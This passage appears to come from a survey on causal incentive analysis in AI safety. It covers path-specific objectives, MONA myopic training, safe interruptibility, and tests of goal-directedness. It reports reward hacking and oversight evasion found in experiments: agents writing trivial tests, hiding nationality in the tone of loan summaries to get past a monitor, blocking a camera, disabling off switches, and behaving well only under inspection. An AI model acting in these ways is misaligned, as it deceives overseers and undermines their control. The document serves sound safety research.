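| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Under the ordinary objective, the panda series gets an expected 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks. Under the path-specific objective, users keep the opinion of pandas they would have had after cat posts. Each panda link then has a 40% chance of a click and the expected total is 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ = 0.66, so the system shows cats.

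Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent with this objective has no instrumental control incentive over any later delicate state. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective is an ordinary utility maximiser in the cut diagram, so that diagram shows its incentives. The cut diagram has no directed path from the current action to Z. The agent can still observe Z and respond to it.

No experiment can measure this objective directly when effects spread over several steps. The first click in the panda series determines both whether the user sees the second post and what she thinks of pandas. The objective depends on how a user would act if she had clicked on the first panda post, and so was still on the site, but had the opinion of someone who never saw it. Designers can calculate this behaviour in a simulator they control, but elsewhere they need further assumptions.

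### Two experiments

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 by taking the long path and 10 by taking the short one. A person, whose position is the delicate state, is standing on the short path, and the agent can knock her into the river.

An ordinary agent barges her out of the way and earns 10. The path-specific agent plans as if she will stay where she is now, so barging cannot open the short path in its plan. It takes the long path and earns 1. When Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which neither agent knew about, the ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1.

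They then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. When it occasionally pushed the person in by accident, it used the short path because the way was clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and its score with the penalty fell to 0.9. This agent adapts to a change in the delicate state that it did not try to cause, and it has no reason to help the person out of the water.

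The second experiment used an existing simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks recommended articles and scored 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal, so they visited more often, and users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection favours networks that make their users' tastes more predictable.

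Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and changed only the score used for selection. They tested three versions, which calculated the score as if preferences had stayed at their starting values, as if recommendations had been random, or as if each user's preference for their favourite topic had strengthened slightly at every step. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The version using random recommendations did slightly better than the others.

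None of them stopped the drift in users' tastes. Even recommending articles at random changed tastes, because seeing a topic was enough to increase interest in it. Accurate recommendations changed tastes faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

### Not trying to influence, and trying not to

A path-specific agent does not try to influence the delicate state, but it does not try to avoid influencing it either. Suppose the agent can now run past the person on the short path, but will knock her into the river. Its reward of 10 comes from arriving early and does not depend on whether she falls in. The path-specific objective therefore gives the short path the full 10, so the agent takes that path and knocks her in.

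An impact penalty would prevent this but, as Carey warned, it would also give the agent a reason to control the variable. If the agent loses 11 utility whenever the person ends up in the river, the short path is worth −1, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person decides to swim, the agent will give up as much as 11 utility to stop her.

*Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* considers a penalty for departing from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent is then not penalised for the swimmer going in, because she would have gone in anyway. But if she sees the agent coming and stays on the bank to talk, the outcome differs from this baseline, and the agent can avoid the penalty by pushing her in. The path-specific agent has no reason to stop her swimming or to make her swim.

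Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but user tastes in their simulation were not. Stability is also hard to prove, because a single harmful action can refute it after any number of harmless ones.

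Armstrong and Gorman describe a worse failure, in which the agent acts as though the incentive were still there. A mobile game chooses each new player's opponent and earns money when players buy weapons. A longsword and a more expensive mace are equally good, but a player who loses to someone with a mace overrates maces and buys one. The designers try to remove the incentive to exploit this by having the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

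But losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one. The changed ranking and the new skill always occur together in the system's data, so the system can't learn from the data which of them leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps matching new players with mace-wielders. Armstrong and Gorman expect similar trouble whenever a protected variable shares information with an unprotected one.

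Researchers from Everitt's group agreed in the comments that an agent may influence a variable it has no incentive to control, and said they had added "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman thought the problem was not limited to side effects, since an agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. Holtman proposed giving the player's skill its own node and rerouting that too. He acknowledged that each further rerouting would make the system worse at earning money, and that choosing opponents at random would eventually be simpler.

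### Choosing what to protect and what to compare it with

Designers have to decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a complicated ethical decision. In their simulation, they considered it acceptable for the agent to build loyalty through good service but not to shape preferences. Someone worried about compulsive use would treat loyalty as delicate too. Each delicate variable also needs its own node in the diagram, and the designers must be able to observe it at least partly.

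Designers then need a baseline for how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues describe three kinds and show that several earlier proposals amount to choosing one of them.

| Baseline | Assumed value of the delicate state | What designers need | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Its current or starting value | A record of that value | Judging the future by the current reward function |
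| State rule | Whatever a simple rule of change predicts | Knowledge of how it usually changes | None |
| Default policy | Its value if a trusted policy had acted | A simulation of the whole system | The counterfactual reward function |

They consider the default policy the most principled choice and treat the other two as approximations to it. A fixed state is adequate if little would have changed without the recommender. Over a long period it may be badly wrong, because people's tastes change even without a recommender, and the agent would be planning for tastes that users no longer have.

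The default policy must be acceptable. If the panda series were the default, the path-specific objective would give that series the full 2 clicks, because users would become fond of pandas under the default as well. The system would then show pandas. It would have no incentive to change anyone's opinion, but its baseline would already include the change. A company would have this problem if it used its existing recommender as the default and that recommender manipulated people.

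The baseline also must not depend on what the agent does, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. An earlier method for the same simulation moved the networks between groups of users at every step, so that no network would benefit from the changes it caused. But each network returned to the same users after a fixed number of steps, which weakened the incentive without removing it. The method slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the networks more accurate and the drift greater.

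### Cutting off the future

A designer who cannot say which parts of the world need protection can instead choose which routes of influence to remove by time. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training an agent on one step at a time. The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when an agent covers a camera and later takes advantage of not being seen.

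Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what actually happens after the action.

Holtman's planner never builds the machine that would let it make 50 paperclips a day instead of 10 if its horizon is too short. A MONA agent can build it while looking only one day ahead. If the overseer understands the machine's purpose and gives each day of building an approval of 100, building scores 100 and ordinary production scores 10, so the agent builds the machine. If the agent could instead spend those days on a device that makes the paperclip counter read too high, an overseer who cannot see what the device is for would have no reason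 to approve of it. The agent would then make paperclips, without the overseer having to detect the fraud.

In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, action a_i affects state s_i, which affects all later states and their rewards. In MONA's diagram, only r_i^I and r_i^A are utility nodes, so later rewards don't count. Farquhar and colleagues applied the usual path test to each diagram and proved that the MONA agent can have a control incentive over s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but not over any later state or reward. The ordinary agent can have such an incentive over all of them. The MONA agent still has reason to impress the overseer, because r_i^A is a utility node.

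### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of these used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In those two, both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also influenced what the model learned to do in the first.

In one setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The dataset had 1,149 problems, 500 of them reserved for evaluation. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the prompt told it to be a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

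After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers generated data in which nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

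The ordinary agents scored above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. These agents had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

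The monitor did not cause this concealment. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead of penalising them. *MONA Three Month Later*, an update by the same team, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it found the hidden code first.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both in. The approval used in MONA came from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results, the agent cheated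 in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training. After MONA training, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always cheated, to check whether MONA had worked only because its agents never came across the trick. MONA trained the cheating out. They also report a setting that did not work, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary training was supposed to teach the agents to collude, but the agents tried various ways of colluding and never settled on one, so there was no lasting misbehaviour for MONA to prevent.

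### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from, much as a path-specific objective depends on its baseline. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried an alternative source of approval. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the success of that decision served as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen copy by conveying nationality through tone. Although the agent was still trained on one step at a time, the reward for that step now depended on the outcome.

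They describe several ways for an overseer to decide which actions to approve. In the most restrictive, she approves only actions that would help her finish the task herself. She can allow more by judging whether an action would help the agent finish it. Using a prediction market to forecast the reward is riskier because traders may foresee a high reward without telling her that it comes from cheating. In the least restrictive, she lets the agent finish the task and bases her approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

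Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, puts the difficulty to Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. An overseer will not approve of an action that prepares for a high reward if she does not foresee the reward, or if she foresees both the reward and the cheating. The danger is that she can tell a plan will produce excellent figures but cannot tell how. An agent that sets up a company or writes another optimising program could put her in that position. Lindner accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely when a person imagines the consequences for herself. His team had no general answer for how to design the approval.

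Filan also questioned the programming result. A trivial test can be correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would give it full marks, and MONA would not favour a better one. Lindner agreed that the judge probably also favoured more thorough tests, although it wasn't instructed to, and said the team had not run the experiment with correctness as the only criterion. He argued that a human overseer would have a similar rough sense that ten identical tests are odd. The result therefore depends on both the missing arrows and an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest first step.

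An overseer's judgement is also expensive, so developers would probably train a model to imitate it. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. The best agent trained with learned approval never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of episodes, and an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might improve its performance or bring the cheating back.

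### The cost in performance and the hacks that remain

MONA agents normally earn less of the reward they train on than ordinary agents do. That is an advantage if the missing reward would have come from cheating, but MONA agents may also miss good strategies that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second Go game against Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant.

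The loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the true future value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. If approval equals the value an expert could achieve from there on, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur's evaluations to measure how far it would surpass the amateur. Lindner expected MONA to reach superhuman performance in some areas because people can recognise a good research proposal they wouldn't have thought of. He also said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations than it achieved.

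Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent plan several steps ahead before relying on approval. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon compensated for inaccurate approval but also made cheating more likely. But Farquhar and colleagues also constructed a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming setting, some agents wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Lindner recommends making each step as long as possible, but too short for the agent to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. A very capable agent might need very short steps, which would leave more of the planning to the overseer.

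Recent evidence suggests that cheating within a step can account for much of the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model trained on whole conversations, with a reward model scoring each reply. The reward kept rising, but performance on a separate evaluation improved and then declined. The model had learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once, when training on single replies, so training on one reply at a time would not have prevented them.

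The theorem also concerns only what training rewards. In *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (2025), Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that a trained agent might have goals of its own and use a single step to commit its future self to pursuing them. MONA does not reward this, but the diagram does not rule out an agent that does it anyway.

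## Checking that a trained system matches its diagram

An influence diagram supports conclusions about an agent that uses the actions and observations shown to maximise the utility shown. Engineers who program a planner can compare its code with the diagram. With a trained system they have much less to compare, because they choose only the environment, the reward and the learning algorithm, and training produces the policy. To find out which diagram a trained system fits, researchers have analysed learning algorithms, run experiments on behaviour, and worked out what a capable agent must have learned about its world.

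### How learning algorithms respond to interruptions

Two agents with the same reward and environment can treat a stop button differently because they learn in different ways. The early results concern agents that store a separate value for each action in each state. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns 0. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, less than sorting does. A robot that counts the interruptions as part of its task learns to stay indoors, although its operators would rather it carried boxes.

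Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property. Sarsa does not, but a simple modification of it does.

The two algorithms differ in one term. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning moves its estimate of the action's value towards

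r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. Sarsa moves its estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action that actually follows. Q-learning therefore values going outside by the best thing to do there, which is to carry a box, even if the human often makes the robot stop instead. Sarsa averages in the stops.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend it to anything that can change the action a policy selects, such as a safety filter, a human override or a damaged motor. They point out that an agent can avoid such changes by steering towards situations where overseers interfere less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or by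 adopting a policy that looks acceptable to whoever inspects it.

One of their experiments allows both. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either setting. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. To ensure exploration, the environment reverses the agent's choice between simulation and reality 10% of the time. The averages below follow from these rules.

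| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Virtual Sarsa updates its estimates with the next action its policy would choose, and Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually happens. Evolution strategies test whole policies and favour those with the highest reward. They produced a policy that behaves well in the simulation, which lets the agent exploit the flaw in reality. An agent that always completed the task honestly in reality would average a reward of 1.8. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents with the lowest reward are the most desirable,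 because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Q-learning behaves here like the best agent for a diagram without a supervisor, while evolution strategies produce the best agent for the diagram with one. A modeller who knows only the reward and the environment therefore cannot tell which diagram to use.

In a gridworld with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, and the other two algorithms disabled it. In another gridworld, drinking whisky makes an agent's later actions mostly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignore changes to their future actions, whether from whisky or from interruptions, while the other two avoided it. Designers can correct this by recording the action the agent chose rather than the one the whisky altered, so that the algorithm treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment.

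Developers now often train language-model agents by rewarding the outcome of a whole attempt. In that respect the training resembles evolution strategies more than Q-learning, so one should not expect it to ignore interruptions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines how such training affects whether a model gives up a familiar action that has started to fail. Before reinforcement learning, the models mixed persisting and switching much as their training data did. Afterwards, they switched more when switching helped and less when it did not. But if switching was rare in the original data, reinforcement learning made it even rarer, because the training can only reward actions that the agent takes. An agent might therefore leave its stop button alone simply because it has never tried anything else. This is less reassuring than indifference to the button, since a later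 version of the agent may try something else.

### Finding the decisions and the utility by experiment

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition suggests experiments that can recover a diagram from behaviour.

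Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right.

Kenton and colleagues add a node for each variable's mechanism, the rule that sets the variable. In their example of a mouse seeking cheese on ice, the slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, the usual place of the cheese is the mechanism for its utility, and its decision rule is the mechanism for its choice. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and checks whether its decision rule changes. Suppose the cheese is usually on the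 right and the mouse has learned to go right. It will learn to go left if the cheese is usually on the left instead, or if the ice usually carries it in the opposite direction to the one it chooses. The diagram therefore gets an arrow from each of these two mechanisms to the decision rule.

The experimenter must then distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position is only a means. Getting the cheese is the utility, because it has no further effects to cut off and the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is. If the mouse's choice had no effects at all, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to anything, which identifies the choice as a decision.

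Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any rule on any variable. The procedure fails if two agents share a utility, as the human and the robot do in CIRL, because it merges the two agents into one. Its result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the real utility, the procedure labels one of that utility's causes as the utility.

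By this definition, most policies produced by reinforcement learning stop being agents when training ends because they no longer adapt, and the agent is instead the training process. To apply the test, developers would have to retrain the system in each altered environment, which is practical for a simulated mouse but very expensive for a large language model. A model that adapts to what it reads may be easier to test because the experimenter can describe the change to it, as they could to a person.

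Mechanism nodes can also reveal an ambiguity in an ordinary diagram. If engineers fit the predicted-clicks recommender to records of past users, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictor and therefore the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not this happens. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical incentive tests are reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanism nodes of non-decision variables.

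### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

These experiments classify a system as an agent or not. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a proposed utility function predicts what a system does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision D with k possible actions, it is

MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(D | Pa(D)) − ln(1/k)].

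Here π_β is a model of an imperfect agent that favours actions with higher expected utility, and β sets how strongly it favours them. The second term is the score of a random guess.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

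Investigators who don't know a system's exact utility function can choose a variable and search for the utility function over it that best predicts the system's behaviour. For example, they could test whether a recommender acts as if it were trying to change users' preferences, without first guessing the direction of the change. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if every path from a system's decisions to a distant outcome runs through some earlier variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. Evidence of a long-term goal may therefore appear in the system's short-term effects.

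The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards the policy's own actions, as Holtman's R^π does, so the variables should describe the world outside the system. If investigators omit the variable the system pursues, the system's score may be misleadingly low. They also need to run different policies in the environment, because records of past behaviour are not enough.

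### Recovering the agent's model of the world

A diagram also contains claims about what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned causal relationships of this kind if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. An outsider can recover these relationships by observing which decision the agent makes after each change.

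The holiday example shows how this works. The beach has a utility of 10 in good weather and 0 in bad, the museum has a utility of 6 in either, and there is no forecast. Suppose an outsider does not know the chance g of good weather but can watch what an expert chooses. The outsider announces that with probability m someone will force the weather to be good, and will otherwise leave it alone. The expert should switch from the museum to the beach when

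10 × (m + (1 − m)g) = 6.

If she switches at m = 0.2, then g must be 0.5, so we can infer her model of the weather from her choices. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover all the causal relations among the variables that influence the agent's utility, including variables the agent cannot observe.

The theorem requires the agent to do well under every mixture of local changes to every variable in the environment, when it knows which change has occurred. The outsider must know the agent's utility function. The agent's decision must not affect any part of the environment that in turn affects its utility. This excludes most agents that act over time, though Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the restriction. The result holds for almost all diagrams, and the exceptions have finely tuned probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered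 model is slightly inaccurate and may omit weak causal links.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that act over time. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. An outsider can then estimate the probability P of any transition from one state to another with an error of at most

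√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The outsider offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, one goal might be for an action to succeed at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other for it to succeed more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice indicates how likely it thinks success is. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the maximum error in this estimate is about 0.17 if n is 21 and 0.02 if n is 1,001.

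This theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a finite, fully observed environment with fixed probabilities and no irreversible steps. In experiments, the method still recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the required competence. But Richens and colleagues also proved that even an optimal agent need not have a world model if it is concerned only with the immediate result of its next action. Designers who shorten an agent's horizon to a single step therefore lose this way of checking what it has learned.

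*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that for any suboptimal agent, one can construct a goal on which it performs too badly to meet the competence requirement, so the requirement is too strict if it has to cover every goal. Strong performance on a suitable subset of goals can still certify the agent's model of a particular transition.

Both sets of theorems show that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but they do not locate that model inside a neural network. They also assume that the agent's goal is known, so they can be used to check a diagram's causal arrows but not its utility node.

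### Errors in the model, the exploration and the goal

An agent with the right utility can still depart from its diagram if it has learned the wrong probabilities, especially for rare events. With n = 21 and δ = 0.1, the bound above allows an error of 0.03. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, that error is three times the probability.

A press of the stop button may be such an event. In the original stop-button example, a plain maximiser disables the button if it thinks the chance of a press is above 0.1. If the true chance is 0.05, the diagram predicts that the agent will leave the button alone. But the same bound allows an error of about 0.07, so the agent could believe the chance is 0.12 and disable the button. In Holtman's designs, such errors can't restore a causal path that the designers have removed from the planning world, but the agent may still harm people or equipment by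 mispredicting the effects of its actions.

Exploration can cause harm before the agent has learned anything accurate. The guarantee for Q-learning holds in the limit and requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including disabling the stop button if that is one of the actions.

Interruptions must also fail sometimes during learning. If humans stopped a robot whenever it went outside, it would never learn what carrying boxes was worth. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient, an interruption can take effect as rarely as 90% of the time on the agent's hundredth visit to a state, and 99% on its ten-thousandth. An operator facing a dangerous machine would not accept that failure rate. Engineers can train the agent in a simulator first, but it then learns the simulator's probabilities.

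A trained system may also pursue a goal other than its reward. Suppose a mouse trains only in rooms where the cheese is on the right. "Get the cheese" and "go right" predict its behaviour equally well, and it has an MEG of 0.69 for both. The two goals predict different behaviour only when the cheese is on the left. The experiments that Kenton and colleagues propose would not necessarily expose this difference. If the experimenter moved the cheese to the left and retrained the mouse, it would learn to go left, so the training process has cheese as its utility. But the mouse from the original training might still go right.

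MacDermott and colleagues found a milder mismatch in a gridworld where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to up to four, the true reward became a weaker explanation of the best policy, because more policies would have done well by chance. A utility function that rewarded only the nearest goal squares explained the same policy better. They suggest that future experiments might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when the situation changes, from spurious ones that only fit the training data.

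### An agent inside the world it models

A causal influence diagram leaves the agent's decision free until the agent supplies a function that sets it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that real agents are not separate from their environments in this way. An agent's hardware is part of the world, so its actions have physical causes, its parts can change or work against each other, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world. This makes it unclear what it means to vary the action and leave everything else as it was.

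This causes practical problems when something in the world, such as the supervisor who runs the policy in a simulation, responds to the agent's whole policy instead of its individual actions. A diagram with arrows only from the agent's real actions would not explain why the agent behaves well in the simulation.

Kenton and colleagues describe another case involving two agents, A and B. A's action affects only B's utility, while B's action affects both utilities. No path leads from A's action to A's utility, so in the diagram A has no reason to prefer one action over another. But if B adapts its decision rule to A's, A can gain by adopting a rule that encourages B to help A.

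AIXI is a mathematical model of a theoretically ideal agent that considers every computable environment and learns which one it is in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI is not one of these, because AIXI itself is not computable in the required sense. Theorems that assume the agent considers the true environment then no longer apply.

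Adding nodes to the diagram addresses part of the objection. Langlois and Everitt draw the policy as a node with arrows to the actions, and the rule that modifies the actions as another node with arrows to both the policy and the actions. The usual path analysis can then reveal an incentive to shape the policy for an inspector. Kenton and colleagues instead represent the policy as a mechanism node, to keep it distinct from the agent's individual decisions. Mechanism nodes can form loops, as when two agents each adapt their decision rule to the other's, and a loop may have one stable solution, several or none. Their recovery theorem assumes that agents don't exploit the influence of their own rules on others. It is still an open question which trained agents learn to exploit this influence.

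Neither kind of node gives an agent a model that can contain the agent itself. The objection is weaker against a planner that engineers write as a separate program, because they stipulate that the action is free in the planning world. The calculation is well defined regardless of the machine's physics, although the machine running it is still part of the environment.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

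Language-model agents are the hardest systems to match to a diagram, because their goals come partly from training and partly from a prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully eight models used their abilities to pursue a goal in the prompt. Poor performance alone would not answer this, since a model may fail because it lacks the necessary skill. They therefore define goal-directedness as

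(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. A random pair averages 15 cm, the model's measuring skills would allow it to average 18 cm, and it actually averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

In the real tests, each model worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It could measure a block any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers first tested skills such as measuring and planning separately, then simulated how well a model with those skills should do on a larger task. They ran each model 30 times on each task and skill test. In some tasks, they also replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia passages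 to 20% of the replies.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task, and most built worse towers than their skills allowed. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still performed well below its potential. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

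These models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The study also left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an agent whose behaviour held up when researchers transformed its tasks without making them harder, and when it had to reach intermediate goals, but was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant cues that resembled goals. The paper also uses probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasons. If such methods become reliable, they could help identify what a system is pursuing without waiting for a situation where two possible goals conflict.

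Stating a reward in a prompt does not necessarily make it the agent's utility. In 240 runs with two models, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. In direct tests, language models' compliance with shutdown requests varies with the model and its instructions.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, and either aim would discourage repeated measurements. A low score may therefore mean that a model is balancing several goals. A diagram with only the tower's height in its utility node would then be wrong, even if the blocks, the measurements and the causal arrows were all correct.
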